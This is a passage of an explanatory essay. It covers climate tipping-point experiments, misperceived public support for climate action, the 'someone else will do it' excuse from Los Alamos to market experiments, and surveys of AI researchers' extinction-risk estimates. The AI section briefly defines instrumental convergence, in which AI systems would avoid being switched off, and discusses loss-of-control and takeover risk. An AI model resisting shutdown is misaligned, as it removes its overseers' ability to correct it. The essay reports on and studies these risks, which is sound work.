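The reason lies in what one player's chips can achieve. Suppose that the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 15 chips each. A player who buys her 15 pays €6 and saves herself €15. She would still do this if the loss were only €10, which is why uncertainty about the damage made no difference. (If the damage might have been less than €5, it could well have mattered.)

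But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the chip's direct benefit, but an expensive chip costs her €1. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they would all gain if everyone bought the full 20. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the condition for taking part, each player's Δp is large when the threshold is known and the others have done their share, but tiny when the threshold is uncertain.

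How precisely must people know the threshold before cooperation returns? An expensive chip pays for itself when

X/R + b ≥ c

where X is the loss, R is the width of the range in which the threshold may lie, b is the chip's direct benefit to the buyer and c is its price. With a loss of €15, R can be no more than 15/(1 − 0.05), or 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared ranges on both sides of this line, with ten groups for each.

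| Where the threshold may lie | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 for certain, 6 with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None, though one cut the risk by 7 points | 18% |

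Players kept cooperating when they knew the threshold to within 3% either way, but cooperation collapsed when they knew it only to within 7%. Their pledges also became less reliable. Players used pledges to announce what they would do when keeping them was in their own interest, and otherwise mainly to get others to contribute. A government's ambitious pledge may therefore reflect what it wants from other governments more than what it plans to do itself.

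Scientists cannot estimate climate thresholds with anywhere near such precision. Barrett and Dannenberg cite one estimate that puts the danger point for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty would have to fall almost to zero before countries had a reason to stay below the threshold, and that this will never happen.

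That may be too pessimistic. In the formula, the tolerable range grows in proportion to the loss. If each player stood to lose €100, each should be willing to buy expensive chips even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, as long as the others did too. A severe enough hazard might sustain cooperation despite great uncertainty, but Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses that large. Their players were also students who knew the exact odds, had equal means and played for real only once.

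Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that countries should rely less on fear of climate change and more on penalties they create themselves. They used as a model the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. A country that would lose more from such restrictions than it would gain by free riding should join, as long as it expects others to join.

### What people think others would do

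Many people will make a sacrifice for their group if enough others do too, even when free riding would benefit them more. This is called conditional cooperation. In a 2001 experiment, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked students how much they would give to a common fund for each average amount the rest of their group might give. Keeping the money was always the most profitable choice. Even so, about half of the students gave more when the others gave more, while just under a third gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave.

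A conditional cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma behaves like a player in an assurance game, because she dislikes being the only one who contributes but is happy to contribute when others do. Her beliefs about what others will do can therefore affect her choice, even when she would make more money by free riding.

Those beliefs seem to be wrong nearly everywhere. Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024). Of these, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and 89% wanted their governments to do more. Asked what share of their compatriots would give the 1%, people in every country guessed too low. Their average guess was 43%, according to Our World in Data.

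A perception gap is the difference between how many people hold a view and how many people others think hold it. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) measured this gap for particular climate policies in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. They asked 6,119 Americans to estimate public opinion and compared the estimates with polls that used the same wording.

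| View | Share of Americans who hold it | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, returned to the public through tax breaks | 67% | 37% |
| Support wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support a requirement for 100% renewable electricity | 66% | 40% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

At least roughly four in five respondents underestimated each figure, and average estimates were too low in every state. Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, but even Democrats thought they were in the minority. People who followed conservative news or lived in more conservative places made larger errors, though this doesn't prove that either caused the errors.

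Some of the gap probably comes from how people guess. When they aren't sure of a percentage, they tend to choose one near the middle, so they underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities. This habit can't be the whole explanation, because it would not lower the estimate for a 67% majority to 37%.

The gap between perceived and actual opinion also varies by question and country. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) found that people in 11 countries underestimated how many of their compatriots believe in human-caused climate change, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. But *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs* (Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues) found that the typical respondent in a German survey slightly overestimated support for most measures.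 For example, the median guess was that 47% of Germans supported a carbon tax, while the survey's actual figure was 41%.

### How a false impression could sustain itself

Suppose that ten neighbors decide each year whether to give to a climate fund. Three never give and one always does. The other six give only if they expect a certain number of givers, counting themselves, and their minimums are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If everyone expects four givers, exactly four will give, so nobody has a reason to reconsider. If everyone expects seven, seven will give. The group could stay at four givers for years, even though an announcement that seven were willing would have permanently raised the number to seven. Similarly, some employees of AI companies have signed public statements to show colleagues how many of them share a worry.

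The result is fragile, however. Suppose the six have slightly higher minimums, from 3 to 8. After the same announcement, only six people give. They expect six the next year, and five give. The number falls by one each year until only the neighbor who always gives is left. The announcement raised giving for a few years, but the increase could not last because people were less willing to give than they had said.

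### Correcting the impression

The Nation (2025) described an experiment in which Americans divided a sum of money between themselves and a climate cause. On average, they thought 61% of people believed citizens should try to fight climate change. Telling them that the true figure was 79% raised donations by $16 per person. Early results like this raised hopes that such messages could be a cheap and powerful way to get people to act.

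Later experiments show that people accept the correction. In a follow-up test in Brazil, where the gap had been largest, Geiger and colleagues' message raised estimates of public belief by about 11 points. Barnfield and colleagues showed half of their 2,801 German respondents a page of poll results before the 2021 election. Two weeks later, that half's estimates of support for climate policies were still 2 to 3 points higher than the other half's. Among the third who had guessed lowest, estimates of support for a carbon tax rose by about 8 points.

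People's plans hardly changed. In the 11-country study, Geiger and colleagues found strong evidence that the message had no effect on people's willingness to change how they live or on the priority they wanted the government to give to climate change. It may have made believers slightly more willing to speak up, by a twentieth of a standard deviation, but the margin of error includes zero. Barnfield and colleagues found no effect on support for policies or on plans to fly less, use public transport or switch to green power. Their respondents became a little more confident that parliament would pass climate laws, but the increase faded within two weeks. The German experiment is a weak test of the idea, since most respondents had not been underestimating support.

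*Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports on five experiments by Kevin Tiede and colleagues with more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one, 37% of participants said they were willing to give 1% of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, but 4% did so when the researchers offered them the chance. Participants had guessed that 34% would be willing, which was nearly right, and that 23% would donate, which was almost six times the actual share.

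People can underestimate what others say they would do and overestimate what others actually do. Accurate information about both would discourage a conditional cooperator who cares about what others do. When Tiede and colleagues told people that 68% of others were willing to donate, they said they were more willing themselves but did not clearly donate more. People told that only 4% had donated did not donate less.

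This is better evidence than a survey about intentions, but it isn't conclusive. Only about 4% of people donate anyway, so bad news can't lower the figure by much, and a modest rise would be hard to detect. Giving 1% of income to a particular charity on the spot is also a lot to ask, and Tiede accepted that willingness and donation were not fully comparable. Madalina Vlasceanu, a Stanford researcher who was not involved, told Milligan that people may need to hear such messages repeatedly, or to see others act. She thought visible behavior such as protesting might influence others more than private donations.

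The evidence suggests that the perception gap is real in many places but is not the main reason people don't act. Correcting it can make people a little more willing to say what they think. But it has not reliably led them to donate, perhaps because many were never as willing as they said in surveys, or because one person's donation still makes almost no difference to the climate.

### Winners and losers within countries

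Barrett and Dannenberg's players all had the same costs and the same amount to lose, whereas real climate policy takes far more from some people than from others. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that evidence for the free-riding account of climate politics is weak considering how many scholars accept it, and that conflict between the winners and losers from climate policy inside each country explains inaction at least as well.

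Suppose that closing a country's coal plants would save 10 million households €80 each in energy and health costs, even if no other country did anything, but would cost 5,000 mine owners and workers €100,000 each. The country as a whole would gain €300 million, so it has no reason to wait for others. But the plants may stay open, because the owners and workers will fight hard to avoid losing €100,000 each, while few households will fight for €80. A mine owner has a clear reason to keep taking part in a shared hazard, since he gains a great deal from it and the damage falls mostly on other people.

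Aklin and Mildenberger's main evidence was that governments adopt climate policies whether or not other countries do or a treaty is in force to restrain free riders. For example, the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, but the European Union ratified it the next year and began trading emission permits in 2005. They also pointed out that many facts fit both accounts. A government that refuses to act and blames China could be free riding, or it could be using China as an excuse to protect its own coal industry.

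In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz surveyed opinion in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for limiting fossil fuels only if other countries did the same. People were more willing to punish polluting countries with sanctions. Conditional cooperation may therefore describe how people behave toward their neighbors better than what they want from their governments.

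Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that free riders need not react to one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by continuing to pollute, whatever the others do, so a government that ignores its neighbors' policies may be free riding as the theory describes. It would still make the cuts that were worthwhile for its own country. The extent of its free riding would be the gap between those cuts and what would be best for all countries together, which is much harder to measure than whether one country copies another.

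The two accounts can both be true. If a policy prevents €1 billion of climate damage worldwide but only €20 million at home, the people who gain at home have little to fight for, and a small coal industry can defeat them. If other countries promised matching cuts, the supporters would have more to gain. People also free ride within the country, because each of the 10 million households can leave the campaigning to others, as the producers can in Olson's tariff example.

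The objection changes which mistaken beliefs are likely to matter. Learning that 69% of people would give 1% of their income won't make the owner of a coal mine close it, but a politician choosing between him and the public might decide differently if she knew how much support she had. According to Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, researchers asked 191 delegates at the United Nations Environment Assembly what share of people worldwide would give that 1%, and the delegates underestimated it too.

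## "If I don't, someone else will": from Los Alamos to the laboratory

Many of the scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, had joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, mainly because they feared that Germany would get one first. Toward the end of 1944, it became clear that Germany had given up trying. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, asked to go home. Holdren wrote in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds after that.

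### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

Rotblat had thought that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remark over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. The physicist Niels Bohr also talked to him about a coming nuclear arms race between East and West, a danger the whole world would share. In October, James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

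*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay Rotblat wrote some forty years later, lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. Most often, they were curious whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed the project should have stopped, but feared that taking an individual stand would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought all these people were a minority, and that most scientists had no scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

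This is the testimony of one man, the one who left, and his colleagues knew less than he did. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, the historian Martin Sherwin was surprised that anyone at Los Alamos had known about the Germans as early as October 1944. But ignorance can't explain why people stayed after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

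Rotblat's list of reasons doesn't include the belief that someone else would have done the work. But many of the scientists came to Los Alamos because of a similar fear, that Germany would build the bomb if the Allies didn't. That reason disappeared in 1944, and the work continued for other reasons.

Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb, and his colleagues could not learn from it that one of them had left on principle. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of spying for the Soviets. He showed that it was false, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland.

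### Glover's bandits

The argument that someone else will do it anyway can be used to defend almost anything. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a scientist who thinks his country should not develop chemical and biological weapons, but who takes a job developing them because someone else would if he didn't. Glover pointed out that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer too. Few people would accept the argument from the killer, but Glover thought that anyone who judges actions by their consequences would find it very hard to answer.

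Jonathan Glover distinguished the argument "if I don't, someone else will" from the claim that one's own effect is too small to matter. In his example of the second, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. Every plate held 100 beans, so the villagers go just as hungry as before. But no villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody.

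Glover answered that if 100 acts whose individual effects are too small to notice together do a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it. The same reasoning applies to a driver whose own emissions nobody could detect, but not when the outcome is all or nothing, as in an election that one side wins by a thousand votes.

It also doesn't address the weapons scientist's argument that someone else would do the work. If another bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who stays at home, the villagers lose all their beans whatever one bandit decides. To judge the scientist's argument, we need to know whether a substitute would come, whether that person would do more or less harm, and whether being replaceable excuses the scientist.

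Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide the energy company Enron's losses, said that if he had refused, his employers would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it." *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him as an example of the "if I don't, someone else will" argument.

### How much a departure removes

If a substitute arrives with 90% probability and does equal work, a person who leaves removes 10% of his contribution to the hazard. More generally, the share he removes is

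1 − r × q

where r is the chance of replacement and q is how much the substitute contributes, compared with what he would have contributed himself. Suppose he had two years left in the job. If his employer needs six months to fill the post and the new person works at 80% of his speed, q is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6.

| Who would take over | r | q | Share of the contribution removed by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
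| An equal, at once | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| Someone slower, after a delay | 90% | 0.6 | 46% |
| A weak substitute for a rare specialist, if anyone | 30% | 0.5 | 85% |
| Someone more zealous, for certain | 100% | 1.5 | −50% |

The replacement argument tends to be weaker for rare specialists because few people can do the work, so the employer may search for a long time and settle for someone less able. If the substitute leaves another team that does the same dangerous work, that team must then fill his job. With so few specialists available, the last job left vacant by these moves may stay unfilled.

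But a pioneer may be easier to replace than he thinks. Rotblat felt especially responsible because he had proposed work on a bomb to Chadwick in 1939, when he knew of nobody else in Britain working on one. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls started independently in Birmingham in 1940, so Britain would probably have had a bomb project without him, perhaps a few months later.

Leaving can do a lot of good even if there is a 90% chance that someone else would do the same work. If a person's work adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, it causes 100 deaths on average. Leaving would prevent an average of ten of those deaths.

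The argument can also be true of each person but false of the group. Suppose a laboratory has ten posts for specialists, and only two other people in the world could fill them. Any one of the ten can truthfully say that the laboratory would replace him. But if three leave together, one post stays empty, and each further departure leaves one more post empty.

### When the substitute would be worse

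Bernard Williams's case of George, from *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), belongs in the last row of the table. George is a chemist with young children, poor health and little hope of finding work. He opposes chemical and biological warfare, but an older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that does research on it. If George refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples, who will push the research harder, so George should accept if only the consequences matter.

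Williams thought this ignored that each of us is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't for other people's. George's opposition to these weapons is also part of who he is, and he would lose his integrity if he had to set it aside whenever a worse man would otherwise take the job.

The appeal to integrity did not persuade Glover. He discussed another of Williams's cases, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. A visitor who refuses avoids killing anyone himself, but nineteen people he could have saved die. Glover said we could admire a man who couldn't bring himself to shoot and still think he had decided wrongly.

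Even so, Glover thought the weapons scientist should usually refuse, because refusing has other effects. He could look for more useful research, while the person who took the job might not have done anything useful otherwise. Colleagues who respect him might come to think less of weapons work, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who took the job in order to do it slowly would have to deceive his employers for years, and might find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life.

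These effects are weakest for someone with no influence, a family to support and no other prospects. Glover admitted that such a person, whose situation is fairly close to George's, might be right to take the job. The effect on colleagues also depends on their knowing why someone refused, and security officers kept Rotblat's colleagues from knowing his reasons. Rotblat later used his freedom to campaign on nuclear weapons with Bertrand Russell and help found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss the nuclear threat. But he met former Manhattan Project colleagues there, so staying to the end had not prevented them from doing the same.

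People who profit from an activity have a reason to say that whoever replaced them would be worse. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then a British minister, opposed suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia because, he said, other Western countries with fewer scruples would quickly fill the gap. He may have been right, but nobody could check the claim unless Britain stopped selling.

### The price of a mouse

In a laboratory, researchers can control whether a participant's refusal makes a difference. In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech asked people whether they would let a mouse die for money, after showing them a video of a mouse being gassed. Legal Planet's *On Our Reading List Market Framing and Morality* (2013) describes the experiment's three settings. Some participants chose between €10 and the life of their mouse. Others bargained in pairs, and if a buyer and a seller agreed on how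 to split €20, the mouse died. The rest traded in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

| Setting | Willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less |
|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 46% |
| One buyer and one seller | 72% |
| Seven buyers and nine sellers | 76% |

In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk said that people in large markets can tell themselves that someone else will trade if they don't. That can't explain most of the increase, because nearly all of it appeared with only one buyer and one seller, when either could save the mouse by refusing.

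The comparison was also flawed because people who decided alone did so once, while the traders had ten rounds, and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller would take in any of them. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Their participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters give 60 francs to pay for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows how many would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

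| | One round | Lowest price in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41% | 69% |
| Market | 42% | 75% |

Bartling and colleagues reproduced the original gap, from 41% to 75%, but traced it to repetition. When the number of rounds was the same, the market made no significant difference. Repetition has an effect partly because a person who gave in once in ten rounds counts as willing. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the figure for ten rounds was 57% both with and without a market.

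### Groups in which one person is enough

Falk and colleagues later tested the replacement argument more directly. In their experiment, 124 people decided alone whether to take €10 and let one mouse die. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, without communicating. Each group member who took the money received €10, but all eight of the group's mice died if even one member took it.

Of those who decided alone, 46% took the money, compared with 59% of those in groups. All the mice in all the groups died. (They were surplus laboratory animals that would have been gassed without the experiment, but the participants learned this only afterwards.)

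A group member's refusal saves the mice only if the other seven refuse too. Suppose she cares only about the outcome and puts the chance of that at p. She should then refuse the €10 if the eight mice are worth more than €10/p to her. At a p of 25%, that is €40. Given how often people took the money, p was about 0.2%, so she should have refused only if the mice were worth around €4,800 or more to her.

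Participants were far more hopeful than that, and those who thought they were more likely to be decisive took the money less often. Falk and colleagues estimated from participants' choices and guesses that only 9% would have let eight mice die for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people's values are distributed, but it suggests that a group can bring about a result that nearly all its members would have prevented.

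Falk and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the mice with a donation to children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 40% kept the money, compared with 58% in groups. The share who kept it rose to 71% when groups unexpectedly had to choose again after learning that someone had destroyed the donation, but it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

In another version, group members took turns and could see what earlier members had done. About a third of those who chose while the donation was still intact took the money, compared with 95% of those who chose after someone had destroyed it.

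This is good evidence that people respond to being replaceable, but not that they deceive themselves about it. Outsiders with no stake in the decision guessed about the same chance of being decisive as the participants did, and both guesses were much too high. About 18% of the people who were sure they would make no difference to the mice refused the money anyway, so they apparently didn't see being replaceable as an excuse.

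The participants lost nothing themselves when a mouse died, whereas people who share a hazard can be harmed by it. But as with the five firms, the risk of being harmed gives them a reason to leave only if leaving lowers that risk.

### Whether a social norm blocks the excuse

If being replaceable serves as an excuse, it should work less well where everyone agrees that the act is wrong. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper, reported that people did not use the excuse when a social norm clearly condemned the selfish choice. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to be selfish if someone else could step in. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) says only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the effect of the excuse.

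A later experiment, reported in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, points the other way. Participants traded in markets where each trade canceled a donation for measles vaccines. In one market, each trader could buy or sell enough to supply everyone, so nobody could reduce the total by holding back. In that market, 83% tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm, compared with 32% when each person could trade three units and 16% when each could trade only one.

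The traders considered such trades about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so they still held the norm but stopped following it. Ziegler and colleagues also showed selected results from earlier sessions to some traders. Those led to believe that more of the others were trading then traded more themselves, which is strong evidence that the replacement argument influenced them. Unlike Bartling and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues found that morals eroded somewhat even in the one-unit market after allowing for repetition, so that dispute isn't settled.

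A norm may therefore restrain people who could plausibly make a difference, but not those who can see that the harm will happen anyway. If so, it might not restrain people in an industry where everyone disapproves of a risk but expects the others to take it.

Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tested this excuse on 2,369 Germans. In one choice, participants could take a flight from Munich to Paris or a train that cost €25 more and emitted far less carbon. A random fifth of the participants had one of their choices carried out, as either a cash payment or a donation to cut emissions. Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. Others read nearly the opposite excuse, that if they didn't take it, the seat might stay empty. In preliminary results, both excuses led to more selfish choices, and the second had the larger effect.

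## What AI researchers and executives believe, and why they say they continue, 2014–2026

Most of the mortgage specialists who sold risky securities before 2008 don't seem to have expected a crash. Some of the people who build AI, by contrast, have said for years that it could destroy humanity. But their estimates of the risk vary widely, and the typical AI researcher is less worried than the best-known warnings suggest.

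### What executives and their staff have said

In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder, said in 2017 that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization, and in 2023 he started a rival company, xAI. Also in 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes all three men in arguing for a worldwide halt. Only Amodei's statement includes a number, and it also covers disasters short of extinction.

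In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

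Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign the statement as easily as someone who put it at 50%, and signing committed nobody to stop. In a poll that July, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement. Signing it is therefore weak evidence of how worried each executive was. But it showed everyone in the industry that the heads of three rival companies were willing to talk about extinction in public.

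In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers could make the risks very small by making the right choices, and rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. This is compatible with his earlier estimate of 10–25%, since he may doubt that everyone will make the right choices.

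Some staff have been blunter. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He claimed that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). A colleague at Anthropic then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026; Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). The safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

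Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. This is the opposite of what we should expect if public warnings about AI were marketing, as skeptics sometimes suspect because a product that might end the world must be powerful. In that case, executives should sound calmer in private than in public. Coxon's is one man's account of other people's conversations, though he had worked at two of the companies. It also doesn't show how common the fear is, because people who speak out after resigning are probably among the most worried.

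### How researchers answer surveys

The best-known survey of AI researchers took place in autumn 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. All of them answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, and nearly all also answered one of three questions about extinction.

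| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if such AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |

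The third row shows that the answers are rough. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the probability should be no higher than in the row above, but the median is twice as high. The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

Still, 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues also asked what speed of progress would make the researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster.

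For this question, respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so nobody had to worry about falling behind a rival. In 2023, then, many AI researchers accepted some risk of catastrophe and thought the work was worth it, rather than reluctantly taking part in something they wanted everyone to stop. This may have changed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. But the question was different, so the two results don't measure a trend.

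In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) surveyed 4,260 people who had written AI papers. In June and July 2024, they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", without mentioning extinction. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. Another 4% concerned keeping AI under control or aligned with human values, which many people would count as part of the same problem. 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

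O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 51% of researchers thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks, was inevitable. These researchers were more likely than others to worry about existential risk and to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Some may welcome the technology they fear, while others may see little point in delaying something they expect to happen anyway.

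*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the smallest of these surveys but best shows who disagrees with whom. It surveyed 111 people with experience or training in machine learning. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought people generally overstate such risks. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the view that the risks are overstated scored 1.6 among safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 among engineers and researchers in industry.

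Field also found that the least worried participants knew the least about safety research. About 63% of all participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Not knowing this research may make people complacent, but people who think a danger isn't real also have little reason to read about it. The comparison depends on about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program.

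The most recent forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from a standing panel that answered between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The table shows the median expert's probability of a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

| Catastrophe occurs by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
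|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Even assuming the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of this catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. The Anthropic researcher put the chance that everyone would die within ten years at more than 10%, so the people issuing warnings in September 2026 were far more worried than the typical forecaster.

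### Why the survey results don't match

The 10%, 5% and 3% figures from different surveys are answers to different questions, so the differences between them aren't evidence that experts disagree about the danger.

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What the main figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Authors at six leading venues | 15% | Probability of extinction or disempowerment: 5% or 10% |
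| Field | People with machine learning experience or training | 10% | Share who think researchers should be concerned: 77% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers posted online | 4% or 7.6% | Share whose main worry is existential risk: 3.4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Standing panel of experts | Does not apply | Probability that AI kills over 10% of people by 2100: 2% or 10% |

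If every researcher thought there was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction and a 90% chance that it would flood the internet with lies, they might all name misinformation as their greatest worry. In that case, O'Donovan and colleagues would correctly report that 0% named extinction, while Grace and colleagues would correctly report a median extinction probability of 5%.

The estimates also depend on the time period and on how the outcome is defined. An event could meet the expert panel's definition of catastrophe and still leave 7 billion people alive, whereas Grace and colleagues counted permanent disempowerment even if nobody died. The panel gave two figures for 2100, one for rapid AI progress and one for slow, so the overall risk depends on how likely each is. Someone who accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 40% chance and slow progress 60% should put the overall risk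 at 5.2%.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts could each choose three areas of risk for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 27%.

Critics have objected more to how Grace and colleagues worded their survey questions than to their calculations. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI, who read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many were written from the viewpoint of people who already expected doom, and noted that some required respondents to assume that AI will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would kill everyone. Others pointed out that AI Impacts, the organization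 behind the survey, had received money from groups that campaign on existential risk.

Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the general question in the first row of Grace and colleagues' table. Respondents didn't have to assume that such AI would exist to answer the other three questions, and the medians for those were at least as high. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace also addressed the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take part. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents received $50. The median answer was 5% both for those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and for everyone else.

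A more serious problem is that the 5% may not reflect what the researchers believe. In another study, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Grace replied that someone who thinks the risk is tiny would naturally write 0% or 1%, and that researchers who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers. Both points seem right, but they don't make the 5% precise. The survey is therefore poor evidence of how large the danger is, though it is good evidence that many AI researchers don't dismiss it.

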